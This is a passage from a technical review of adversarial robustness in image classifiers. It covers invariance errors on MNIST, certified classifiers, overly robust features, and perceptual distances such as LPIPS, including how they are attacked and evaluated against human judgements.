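Mistakes of this kind are invariance errors. To define them formally, start from an input x that the classifier f labels correctly, so that f(x) = O(x) = y, where O is again the labelling oracle. An altered input x′ is an invariance error within the budget ε if

$$f(x')=y,\qquad O(x')\notin\{y,\bot\},\qquad \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon$$

A provably robust model can still be wrong when a change within the budget leads people to give the input a new label but the model keeps its answer. As before, the change doesn't count if it makes the input unreadable.

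The first work on these errors set no limit on how much an image could change. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) looked for changes that leave a network's output exactly the same. They built an invertible network, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers and can turn those numbers back into the image. On ImageNet, 1,000 of the numbers served as the class scores, and the rest played no part in the classification. The researchers combined the class scores of one photograph with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had the same scores as the first. The network was about as accurate as an ordinary ResNet-18, with an error rate of 29.5% against 30.4%. A similar attack also worked on a ResNet-152, which isn't invertible.

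Without a budget, the same picture can be both an invariance error and a sensitivity error. Suppose a picture looks like a terrier and a network calls it a goose. This is an invariance error compared with a photograph of a goose, because the true label has changed but the network's answer hasn't, and a sensitivity error compared with a photograph of a terrier, because only the answer has changed. Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) make this point themselves, and Tramèr and colleagues add that an attack with no bound is trivial. To attack a picture of an 8, you could find any other digit that the model misreads as an 8. A budget rules this out by requiring the error to lie close to the original picture, where the model is supposed to be reliable.

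*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses a geometric example to show why a test for one kind of error can miss the other. The task is to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The classifier measures a point's distance from the centre but leaves out 10 of the 500 coordinates. It classifies nearly all test points correctly because those 10 coordinates usually contribute little to the distance.

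An attacker can take a point on the inner sphere and stretch only the 10 coordinates the classifier ignores until the point lies on the outer sphere, which for a typical point is a move of about 0.7. The true label changes but the classifier's measurement doesn't, so this is an invariance error. On the outer sphere, the attacker can slide a point along the surface so that more of its length falls in the ignored coordinates. The classifier then labels it "inner", which is a sensitivity error. Both attacks exploit the same 10 coordinates, but each works on only one of the spheres, so a test for sensitivity errors alone would find none on the inner sphere.

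The 2019 paper also shows an easy way to make a digit classifier robust in ℓ∞, which is to round each pixel to black or white before classifying the image. Almost every MNIST pixel is already close to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.4 per pixel almost never affects the rounded image. But rounding can also erase the difference between two digits. The paper shows a 1 and an altered version that people read as a 4, which become identical once rounded.

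### Redrawing a digit within a budget

Tramèr and colleagues wanted the smallest edit that would make people change their label. Their procedure never consults the classifier under attack, so they could use one set of human labels to test every model. For the ℓ0 norm, which counts changed pixels, it works as follows on a picture of an 8:

1. **Find the nearest digit of another class.** The program collects training images of all the other digits, leaving out the least typical 20%.
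2. **Align it.** It rotates each of these images by up to 20 degrees, shifts it by up to 6 pixels, slants it by up to 20% and resizes it by up to 50%. It keeps the version that differs least from the 8, which in this case is a 3.
3. **Take the difference.** It marks every pixel where the two images differ by more than 0.5.
4. **Cluster the difference.** It groups the marked pixels into patches. Here there are three.
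5. **Select the smallest edit that works.** It applies every combination of patches to the 8, which gives eight candidates. A generative network trained on digits scores how plausible each one is as an example of its class.

In this example, changing one of the three patches is enough to turn the 8 into a 3. The other two would just alter details of the 3. Dropping such unnecessary patches halves the number of changed pixels on average. The successful edits changed about 26 of the 784 pixels.

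The ℓ∞ version is simpler because it limits how much each pixel can change, not how many pixels can change. The program picks a class that is easy to reach (a 1 always becomes a 7 or a 4), aligns an example of that class with the original, and moves each pixel of the original towards the example by up to ε. One of the researchers made the manual edits in an image editor that enforced the limit.

### What 40 people saw

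Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. The researchers used the 70% rule described earlier to decide which labels had changed. Everyone agreed on the labels of 98 of the 100 unaltered images, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

| Budget | Labels changed by the automated attack | Labels changed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| **ℓ0, about 26 pixels** | 55% | Not reported |
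| **ℓ∞ = 0.3** | 21% | 26% |
| **ℓ∞ = 0.4** | 37% | 88% |

The ℓ0 figure may be a little high. Tramèr and colleagues report 55 changed labels, 34 unchanged labels and 18 images without a consensus, which adds up to 107, but there were only 100 images. The text of the 2019 paper gives 48 changed labels, which brings the total to 100, but its table also has 55%. For ℓ∞ = 0.3, the text gives 14 changed labels and the table has 21%. The higher figures may count every image for which a new label got the most votes, but neither paper explains the difference.

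Raising the budget ε from 0.3 to 0.4 increased the success rate of the hand-made edits from 26% to 88%. The contrast between ink and background probably explains much of this. Ink is close to 1 and the background is close to 0. To hide a stroke, an editor can darken it by ε and brighten its surroundings by ε, which leaves a contrast of 1 − 2ε. A new stroke on a black background has a contrast of ε, so it stands out more than the hidden stroke once ε exceeds one third. At 0.3, the new stroke has a contrast of 0.3 and the hidden one 0.4, while at 0.4 the contrasts are 0.4 and 0.2.

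### How the models answered

Tramèr and colleagues next ran several classifiers on the images whose labels had changed. The table shows how often each classifier agreed with people on these images, alongside its nominal robust accuracy under standard attacks. ABS ("analysis by synthesis") and Binary-ABS are two robust digit classifiers from earlier work.

| Model | Nominal robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreement with people at 0.3 | Nominal robust accuracy at 0.4 | Agreement with people at 0.4 |
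|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Undefended ResNet-18** | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| **ABS** | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| **Binary-ABS** | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| **Adversarially trained at ℓ∞ = 0.3** | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |

The undefended network had the worst nominal robust accuracy but agreed with people most often. At 0.3, the two models with the best nominal scores got none of the redrawn digits right. The pattern also held for ℓ0, where the undefended network agreed with people on 80% of the redrawn digits, compared with 27% to 58% for the five robust models.

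These percentages come from small samples. Only 21 labels changed at 0.3, so each image accounts for almost five percentage points. The result for ℓ0 also depends on which undefended network is the baseline. The 2019 paper used a different one, which agreed with people on 54% of the redrawn digits. Two of the five robust models did slightly better, at 56% and 58%.

A comparison within one architecture gives firmer evidence. Tramèr and colleagues trained the same network at ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4, and the versions trained at larger budgets agreed with people less often on the redrawn digits. The network trained at 0.2 gained almost no robustness beyond that budget, keeping the original label on only 6% of images under a standard attack at 0.3. Yet it made more invariance errors than an undefended network on digits redrawn at 0.3 and above.

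### The proof and the conclusion

A team led by Huan Zhang published the certified classifier in 2019. Tramèr and colleagues ran it on all 100 of their automated edits with a perturbation limit of 0.4, including those that had not changed the label people gave. The classifier gave the original label on 96% of these edits and agreed with people on 63% (the figure in the paper's introduction is 60%). It agreed with people on 12% of the 50 hand-made edits.

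The certificate for an image guarantees that

$$f(x+\Delta)=y\quad\text{for every } \|\Delta\|\le 0.4$$

A certificate guarantees that the model predicts y for every input within a certified distance of x. These predictions are all correct only if the true label is also y throughout that region, so the smallest label-changing perturbation, of size ε*(x), must be larger than the certified distance. If it is smaller, the certificate guarantees an error, because the region contains an input that people call something else but the model calls y.

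This also explains the two agreement figures. A model that never changes its answer within the budget is right about exactly those edited images whose true label stayed the same. The automated attack changed 37% of labels and the hand-made edits changed 88%, so the certified classifier scored 63% and 12%. Any other classifier that always kept the original label would have scored the same, so the result comes from proving a constant answer over a region that contains several digits, not from a weakness peculiar to this model.

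If the 50 edited digits are typical, about 88% of test images have a label-changing perturbation within 0.4. The certificate covers at least 87% of test images, so at least 75% (88 + 87 − 100) are in both groups. For each of those images, an attacker can find an input on which the classifier is provably wrong. Its robust accuracy measured against the true labels is therefore at most about 25%. The 88% estimate comes from a sample of only 50, so its margin of error is roughly 9 points.

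### Features that are too robust

A model that ignores the difference between a 3 and an 8 in some pictures might be expected to do badly on ordinary digits too. The certified classifier doesn't, and its nominal robustness carries over to test images it never trained on. Tramèr and colleagues explain how this can happen with a simple mathematical model. Each input is a list of d + 2 numbers, all of which depend on a hidden value z that is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

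$$x_1=\frac{z}{2},\qquad x_2=\begin{cases}+z & \text{with probability } \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right)\\ -z & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad x_3,\dots,x_{d+2}\sim\mathcal{N}\!\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt d},\,k\right)$$

The last part means each remaining number is drawn from a bell curve with mean z/√d and variance k. The oracle uses only x₁, whose sign is the true label. Since x₁ is either +0.5 or −0.5, no change smaller than 0.5 can alter the true label.

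The constant k sets how informative the other numbers are, and in the world at large it is big. With k = 100, x₂ matches z only 50.5% of the time, which makes it nearly useless as a clue. But people who build data sets tidy them, as when the digits in MNIST were centred and straightened. Tramèr and colleagues represent this tidying by lowering k to 1 + α, where α is small; with α = 0.1, x₂ matches z about 95% of the time. They also assume that a small share δ of the labels are wrong.

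They prove two results about classifiers trained on the sanitised data. The most accurate classifier combines all the clues, including the many weak ones from x₃ onwards, and agrees with the oracle on at least 1 − δ of unaltered inputs. But an attacker can nudge all the weak clues in the same direction, as with the linear detector described earlier. A nudge proportional to 1/√d makes the classifier wrong on every input. These are sensitivity errors, because so small a nudge doesn't change the true label.

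The other result concerns a classifier that uses only x₂. Because x₂ is +1 or −1, a change of up to 0.99 can't flip its sign. The nominal robust accuracy at ε = 0.99 is therefore at least 1 − α/2, or 95% in this example, leaving the mislabelled data aside. But a change of just over 0.5 to x₁ flips the true label, and the classifier doesn't use x₁, so its robust accuracy against the true labels is zero.

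Tramèr and colleagues call clues like x₂ overly robust features. They suggest the number of bright pixels in an MNIST image as an example. In MNIST, this number predicts the digit 8 fairly well, and changes of 0.4 don't disturb it. It is presumably a poor clue in handwriting generally, because a thick pen would also produce more bright pixels. The test set can't reveal the problem because its images were tidied in the same way as the training images.

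If the model errs because it relies on clues that only work in tidy data, training on more varied data should help. In the mathematical model, randomising x₂ and the later numbers during training would force a classifier to rely on x₁. For MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues slightly rotated and shifted the training digits before adding the usual adversarial noise. The models then agreed with people more often on the redrawn digits. High nominal robust accuracy also became harder to reach at large budgets, which is what we should expect if some images within those budgets really show another digit.

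Even so, the models trained at large budgets did worse than an undefended network. Rotations and shifts cover only the variations the researchers knew in advance to be harmless. They don't break the link between the number of bright pixels and the digit 8, because a rotated 8 has about as many bright pixels as an upright one. The training also keeps the original label on every noisy image, even if the image now shows a different digit.

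### Training against both kinds of error

Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) blamed the standard training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough clues to predict the label but not for using all of them. They proposed training a second classifier to predict the label from the network's outputs that aren't used for the main classification, while training the network to make this second classifier fail. This pushes the information about the class into the class scores. They proved that under certain assumptions these scores then hold all the information about the label that the image contains, but the method needs an invertible network.

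In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) took a more direct approach and added redrawn digits to the training data. They generated 500 with the automated attack and had ten people label them. They tested on 100 hand-made edits published by Tramèr and colleagues.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Accuracy under a standard attack at 0.3 | Accuracy on redrawn digits |
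|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | 99.9% | 0% | 80.0% |
| **Adversarial** | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| **Adversarial, then redrawn digits with the algorithm's labels** | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| **Adversarial, then redrawn digits with human labels** | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| **Both at once, with human labels** | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

The first two rows confirm that ordinary adversarial training produces more invariance errors. The next two show that the network loses some of its robustness to standard attacks if it is then trained on the redrawn digits, and that the results depend heavily on who supplies the labels. The automated attack often leaves a digit unchanged or ambiguous, so its labels are unreliable, and training on them made the network worse at everything.

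Training on both at once gives the best compromise. Rauter and colleagues average the last two columns, weighted by how often each kind of attack occurs, and the combined method scores highest if redrawn digits make up between 43% and 90% of the attacks. An attacker who can choose would use whichever attack works better, and the combined method also does best by that standard. Its lower score is 71.0%, compared with 57.9% for adversarial training and 0% for standard training.

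The gain is modest, however, and uncertain. With 100 test images, each of the last two columns has a margin of error of up to 10 points. The results also fluctuated during training. The network reached 87% and 76% at one point, but choosing that point by its results on the test images would overstate the network's performance. The network also still agreed with people less often on redrawn digits than a network with no defence did.

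People can't label every attacked image during training on a larger data set, so Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) looked for automatic substitutes in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*. They worked on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the common one, and judged that some perturbations within it change what a picture shows and others don't. Ordinary adversarial training at this budget gave 64.9% accuracy on unaltered images, down from 81.1% with training at 8/255. They attribute the drop to conflicting demands on the model, such as having to classify a picture as "frog" when it has begun to look like a deer.

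In the last part of training, their method alternates between two kinds of attacked image. The first comes from an attack with a penalty on visible change, measured with a perceptual distance, and the network learns to keep its answer. The second comes from an attack without that penalty, and the network learns to give an answer partway between its predictions for the original image and a more strongly perturbed version. The method improved nominal robust accuracy at both 8/255 and 16/255.

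This training method addresses the right problem, but the results don't show that it reduces invariance errors. It uses the network's own prediction in place of a human label, so if the prediction stays the same after a meaningful change to the picture, the training target does too. The evaluation used attacks that rarely alter what a picture shows, so it measured only whether the network kept the original label.

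### Objections to the MNIST result

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image data set on which anyone had achieved strong robustness at sizeable budgets. This is a fair reason, because an invariance error requires a model that gives the same answer across a region large enough to include another class. But MNIST's digits on a black background are very simple images, and changing a few pixels is often enough to turn one digit into another, so the percentages can't be carried over to photographs.

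The budgets are also very large compared with those used for photographs. A budget of 0.3, or about 77/255, is nearly ten times the common budget for CIFAR-10. But the defences' creators chose these budgets, and the certificate at 0.4 was a published claim. The experiment shows that 0.4 was too large for MNIST, but it is weaker evidence about smaller budgets. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 made more invariance errors than an undefended one, though on digits redrawn with larger changes than the networks had been trained to withstand. Those errors are a side effect of the training and don't contradict any claim of robustness at 0.1.

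A researcher made the most damaging edits by hand, but they still count against a claim about every perturbation within a budget, because a single counterexample refutes that claim however it was found. The editor enforced the limit, and 40 other people supplied the labels. Editing by hand makes the experiment hard to repeat on thousands of images, and the automated attack found far fewer label changes at 0.4. A researcher who used only that attack would have concluded that nearly two thirds of the digits were safe from label changes.

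### Evidence from photographs

The strongest objection is that hardly anyone has measured invariance errors on photographs. Tramèr and colleagues point to defences that aimed at 32/255 on CIFAR-10, but they didn't test these defences on people. Other researchers had used perturbations that large to blend one class into another. The deceptive images that Bartoldson and colleagues found at 8/255 are a different case, because the model changed its answer along with most of the raters.

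Yeats, Darwin and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?*, come closest to repeating the MNIST experiment on a larger scale. They used a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, to produce versions of a training image that belong to another class but stay close to the original in ℓ2 distance. They ran experiments on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and for each one made 200,000 such images from 10,000 training images. Ordinary classifiers mostly gave these images the new label, but adversarially trained ones did very poorly, and the larger the perturbations used in their training, the more often they kept the original label.

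Their results also suggest that label-changing perturbations interfere with training. The robust networks tended to misclassify the unaltered training images that had a close neighbour in another class. On SVHN, many of the generated images were at a distance of about 1 from the original, and adversarial training broke down at budgets of 0.5 and above. Yeats and colleagues suspect a connection, because 0.5 is half that distance, and an image halfway between the two might belong to either class.

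The weak point in the work by Yeats and colleagues is that they checked the new labels with an ordinary classifier. Such classifiers change their answers after small perturbations that mean nothing to people. If some of the generated images still show the original class, a robust model that keeps the original label is right about them. Yeats and colleagues acknowledge that the diffusion model sometimes failed on SVHN. Having a panel of people label a few hundred of the images would show how much of the effect is real.

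Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, produced more striking pictures with no limit on the size of the change. Their algorithm starts from a photograph of a goose and changes it in small steps towards a photograph of a Scottish terrier. At each step it removes the part of the change that would affect the network's confidence in "goose" and makes a slight correction to keep that confidence high. The final image looks like the terrier, but a ResNet-50 is still highly confident that it shows a goose. The method worked for nearly every pairing of five ImageNet photographs, on both an ordinary and an adversarially trained network.

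On the ordinary network, this adds little to what standard attacks show, because the final image is a slightly perturbed image of a terrier that the network misclassifies. On the adversarially trained network, faint traces of the starting photograph sometimes remain visible. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that robust networks can be insensitive to changes far larger than the perturbation budget they trained for. This is a defect, but it doesn't show whether their answers are correct inside the budget.

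### Perturbations with a minimum size

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses the usual constraint by requiring the perturbation to be larger than a chosen ℓ2 size. The attack succeeds if the model keeps its correct answer. At each step, the algorithm adjusts the image to make the model more confident in the original label, then pushes the image back out if it is too close to the original.

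On CIFAR-10, the attacked ResNet-18 stayed at 100% accuracy, with almost complete confidence, while the pictures turned into coloured noise. Borji used a VGG-11 that had no part in making the images as a substitute for human viewers, and its accuracy fell from 93% to 48.5% at the largest setting. An adversarially trained network that kept the original label on 45% of images under a standard attack was still fooled every time by this one.

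The CIFAR-10 experiment is a much weaker test of robustness than the MNIST experiment. Its largest perturbations had an ℓ2 size of about 16, more than nine times what a budget of 8/255 allows, so they lie far outside any region where a CIFAR-10 model is supposed to be reliable. Nearly every model failed completely, so the reported correlation with ordinary robustness (about −0.02) was calculated from results that barely varied.

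The second network's answers may also differ from what people see. It may fail because the perturbation works only on the network it was made for, or it may succeed where people can't. In Borji's pilot, five people named the right class for only 8% of the pictures at the largest setting, 40 percentage points below the network. CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, got 24%. Random noise of the same size reduced the second network's accuracy to 14.5%, so the attack preserved something that this network could use and the five people mostly couldn't.

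The pilot also shows that most of these images aren't invariance errors as Tramèr and colleagues define them. Participants could answer "cannot tell", and at the two largest settings they did so 78% and 83% of the time. The published percentages imply that participants named a wrong class in only about 4 of the 35 judgements at those settings. Most of the pictures no longer had a recognisable class, and the definition allows a model to give any answer for such pictures. The model's almost complete confidence is still a fault, because it gives users no warning that the picture shows nothing recognisable. But the fault is in how the model reports its certainty, whereas the certified digit classifier misclassified digits that people could read.

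## Can a perceptual distance replace the norm?

An ℓ2 or ℓ∞ budget can include a redrawn digit and exclude a photograph shifted by one pixel. One proposed remedy is to measure the budget with a perceptual distance, a number meant to reflect how different two pictures look to people. A widely used one is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. It compares what a neural network computes from the two pictures rather than their pixel values.

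### From pixels to features

Structural similarity (SSIM), which dates from 2004, works without a network. It compares the two pictures one small window at a time. If matching windows a and b have means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_ab, then

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

where c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The μ terms compare brightness and the σ terms compare contrast and pattern. The score for the whole picture is the average over all windows, and identical pictures score 1. Adding 0.1 to every value in a mid-grey window lowers its score only to about 0.98. But a small rotation moves edges out of line, which explains the low score of Sharif and colleagues' rotated horse.

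Colour-difference formulas such as CIEDE2000 rescale colours to follow human vision, so that equal distances look about equally large. But they compare each pixel with the one at the same position in the other picture, so a shifted edge still counts as a large change.

LPIPS takes four steps:

1. Run both pictures through an image classifier such as AlexNet and record the outputs of several layers. Each position in a layer has a list of numbers for how strongly various features, such as edges or textures, appear there.
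2. Scale each list to length 1, so that only the mix of features matters.
3. Divide each layer by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers don't outweigh small ones, and join everything into one long list, φ(x).
4. Measure the straight-line distance between the two lists.

In symbols,

$$\phi(x)=\left(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1h_1}},\dots,\frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_Lh_L}}\right),\qquad d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2$$

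where ĝ is a layer's scaled output, and w and h are the layer's width and height. With the five AlexNet layers normally used, the distance can't exceed √10, or about 3.2.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses this version. The original LPIPS also weights some features more than others. Zhang and colleagues learned the weights from people who saw a picture and two distorted versions of it, then chose the one that looked more like the picture.

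### Attacks within a perceptual budget

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a defence against every change that people can't perceive. Nobody can compute that set without asking people, so they used LPIPS to approximate it. Their neural perceptual threat model contains every altered picture x′ for which

$$f(x')\neq y\quad\text{and}\quad d(x,x')\le\varepsilon$$

Searching the set of images within an LPIPS budget is harder than searching a norm ball. An attacker can bring an image back within an ℓ∞ budget by clipping each pixel value. Clipping doesn't work for an LPIPS budget, because a neural network defines the distance and the allowed images form a more complicated set.

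Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks. Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) treats the network as linear close to the current picture. It calculates the step that raises the classifier's loss most for a given change in LPIPS, then moves the picture back if it has left the budget. The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) replaces the strict limit with a penalty:

$$\max_{x'}\ \text{loss}(x')-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\ d(x,x')-\varepsilon\big)$$

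The penalty is zero inside the budget and grows with the distance beyond it. The attack starts with λ = 0.01 and multiplies it by ten whenever the result is too far from the original, up to λ = 100. If the picture is still outside the budget after that, a final step brings it back inside.

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is ordinary adversarial training with the norm ball replaced by an LPIPS ball. A full LPA search for every training picture would take too long, so PAT uses a faster version that raises λ from 1 to 10 in a single run and skips the final step. The distance can be computed with a separate AlexNet or with the classifier being trained. If it uses the classifier, the distance changes as the classifier learns.

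### What people noticed

To check LPIPS against human judgement, Laidlaw and colleagues showed online participants a photograph and an attacked version of it in random order, each for one second, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second between them. Participants then said whether the two were the same or different. The study collected about 14,000 judgements on seven kinds of attack at three sizes. Five of the seven were narrower attacks, including one that alters the data in a JPEG file, one that bends the picture slightly and one that recolours it.

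| Attack | Called different, small size | Medium size | Large size |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ℓ∞ (2, 4 and 8 steps out of 255)** | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| **ℓ2 (about 2.4, 4.7 and 9.4)** | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| **JPEG** | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| **Bending** | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| **Recolouring** | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| **PPGD (LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1)** | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| **LPA (LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1)** | 14% | 27% | 45% |

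People also called 4.1% of identical pairs different, so the lowest figures are close to that error rate. The 39% for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 is about half the detection rate that Redgrave and Czajka found under easier conditions.

LPIPS computed with AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with these percentages. Even an untrained network matched human judgement better than ℓ2 did. Bending a picture and adding faint noise can be equally noticeable and have similar LPIPS distances but very different ℓ2 sizes.

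The correlation of 0.94 is based on averages for 21 combinations of attack and size, so it doesn't show how well LPIPS ranks individual pictures. Part of the correlation is also to be expected from any sensible distance, because it would rise with the size of the attack. And changes made within the same LPIPS budget can differ in visibility. At a budget of 0.5, people noticed a difference in 27% of LPA pairs but only 9% of PPGD pairs. Laidlaw and colleagues describe LPA's changes as imperceptible, which is hard to reconcile with the 27% rate, more than six times the rate for identical pairs.

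### Robustness to attacks not seen in training

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and tested them at the medium sizes. The table shows how often four of the classifiers gave the original label.

| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | Bending | Recolouring | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 89.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
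| **Against ℓ∞** | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| **Against ℓ2** | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| **PAT** | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

An image counts under "all five" only if the classifier withstands every narrower attack on it. PAT reached 32.5% without training on any of these attacks, compared with 12.3% for the next best classifier. It lost some accuracy on unattacked images, and training against ℓ∞ still worked better when the attacker used only ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, the best PAT classifier withstood all four attacks tested on 27.8% of images. A classifier trained directly on those four attacks withstood them all on 21.4% and took about four times as long to train.

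Some of this breadth comes from training on some pictures that exceed the distance budget, because the fast attack used in training skips the step that brings them back within it. When Laidlaw and colleagues added that step for one of their CIFAR-10 classifiers, its accuracy against all four attacks fell from 21.9% to 5.8%. This removed most of its advantage over the best classifier trained against ℓ∞, which scored 4.6%.

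LPA also reduced the PAT classifier's accuracy on ImageNet-100 to 2.4% within the AlexNet budget of 0.5. The classifier did much better when the distance was computed from its own features, keeping the original label on at least 39.6% of pictures at a budget of 0.25. The two budgets are roughly equivalent because AlexNet distances tend to be about twice as large. A classifier can therefore be fairly robust under one network's distance but not under another's, so an LPIPS budget means little unless the network is named.

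### Fooling the distance

LPIPS is computed by a network, so an attacker can fool it in much the same way as a classifier. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested this on BAPPS, the collection of human judgements that Zhang and colleagues used to train LPIPS. They kept the 12,227 cases where everyone agreed which of two distorted pictures looked more like the original. They then altered the picture that the distance ranked as closer until the ranking flipped.

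One test used projected gradient descent and changed no pixel value by more than about 4/255. Another changed a single pixel of the 64 × 64 picture. DISTS is another learned distance, which compares structure and texture. The following figures, calculated from the reported counts, are the shares of all cases in which each distance agreed with people.

| Distance | Before the attack | After small changes to many pixels | After changing one pixel |
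|---|---|---|---|
| **ℓ2** | 80% | 61% | 45% |
| **SSIM** | 81% | 38% | 66% |
| **LPIPS (AlexNet)** | 92% | 20% | 17% |
| **DISTS** | 91% | 72% | 31% |

LPIPS matched human judgments most often before the attack and least often after it. DISTS was nearly as accurate before the attack and withstood the first attack better than ℓ2, so a learned distance isn't always easier to fool than a norm.

The attacker doesn't need access to the distance under attack either. Ghildyal and Liu altered pictures using only LPIPS with AlexNet, then tested them on 18 other distances. Their strongest combination of bending and noise flipped between 10% and 43% of the judgements each distance had got right.

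The comparison assumes that people would still prefer the altered picture. Ghildyal and Liu checked this by looking at the pictures and measuring the average change in pixel values, without a new human study. This check is reasonable for changes of 4/255, but a single altered pixel can be easy to spot in such a small picture.

These attacks make two nearly identical pictures seem far apart. In a robustness test, this would wrongly exclude faint perturbations that the classifier should withstand. The opposite error, a small distance between pictures that look different, is worse for preserving the true label, because the test may then include pictures whose label has changed. LPA searches for perturbations that fool the classifier within the LPIPS budget, so it can exploit this error too. That may be why people noticed its changes more often than PPGD's.

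### Distances made to resist attack

One response is to train the distance on attacked pictures. *R-LPIPS* (2023) trains the weights that LPIPS gives to AlexNet's features in this way and leaves AlexNet unchanged. The resulting distance withstands the tested ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks better than LPIPS does, but it has no robustness guarantee.

Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, offer a guarantee. They first attacked DreamSim, a distance that combines the features of three large image networks. After the attack, DreamSim put a picture that looked unchanged as far from the original as a picture of something else. They then trained a new network to imitate DreamSim's features, with layers designed so that the features never move farther than the input does. For the resulting distance,

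$$\big|\,d(x_1+\Delta,\,x_2)-d(x_1,\,x_2)\,\big|\le\|\Delta\|_2$$

This guarantee depends on ℓ2, the kind of norm that a perceptual distance was supposed to replace. It is also weak at the usual budgets, because LipSim distances range only from 0 to 2, while a perturbation of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 size of 12.2 on a 224 × 224 picture with values from 0 to 1. The guarantee limits how much a small pixel change can alter the distance, but it doesn't ensure that pictures that look different are far apart, since a distance that gave every pair a score of 0 would also satisfy the inequality.

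Robustness used to cost these distances accuracy on unattacked pictures. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, found a way to improve both. They started with the part of CLIP that turns a picture into a list of features, φ, and adjusted it to minimise

$$\max_{\|\Delta\|_\infty\le 4/255}\ \big\|\phi_{\text{original}}(x)-\phi(x+\Delta)\big\|_2^2$$

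The adjusted network learns to give an attacked picture the features that the original network gave the clean one. The distance between two pictures depends on the angle between their feature vectors.

They tested it on NIGHTS, a collection in which people chose which of two generated pictures looked more like a third. One version of CLIP agreed with people on 85.1% of cases without an attack and on none under attack at 4/255. After the adjustment, it agreed on 91.1% without an attack and 71.8% under attack. The gain without an attack is unusual, because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unattacked pictures. It fits the earlier evidence that such training makes a network rely more on features that people use.

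The gain under attack was much smaller on BAPPS, where the same adjusted network reached 74.1% on unattacked cases but only 20.3% under attack. Croce and colleagues also used the distance to detect sexual or otherwise unsafe images by comparing them with known examples. Under attacks with a budget of 8/255, one of their adjusted networks kept 75% accuracy, while the competing distances fell below 40%. These improvements are useful for a content filter, but they hold only against the attacks tested, all of which had norm budgets.

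### What a low score means

Recent measurements show that a single LPIPS value is hard to interpret. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) attacked models that answer questions about pictures. Changes of up to 8/255 made the models less confident in correct answers and more confident in wrong ones, without altering the answers. The paper also measured two harmless edits for comparison.

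| Change to the picture | Average LPIPS (lower is closer) | Average SSIM (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack at 8/255** | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| **Two-pixel crop, then resizing** | 0.074 | 0.696 |
| **Saving as a high-quality JPEG** | 0.006 | 0.967 |

The average attack changes a picture less than the crop does, slightly less by LPIPS and much less by SSIM. A budget large enough to include the typical crop would therefore also include the typical attack. LPIPS varied widely among the attacked pictures, with a maximum of 0.385. Khanmohammadi and colleagues say that some of the changes are visible on close inspection.

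*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) uses LPIPS and DISTS to compare attacks under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute sizes of all changes. Such attacks tend to make large changes to a few values. When Shirian and colleagues limited each change to 4/255, one attack on an ImageNet classifier kept about 95% of its success rate, while its median LPIPS fell by 68% and its median DISTS by 62%. They report this as a drop in measured distortion and say it doesn't establish that people would fail to notice the changes. This caution is justified because they didn't test human viewers.

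### Looking similar and having the same label

Even a distance that perfectly predicted human judgements of similarity might not show whether the true label had changed. Laidlaw and colleagues also distinguish similarity from a change of label, and their participants judged only whether two pictures were the same or different, not what either showed.

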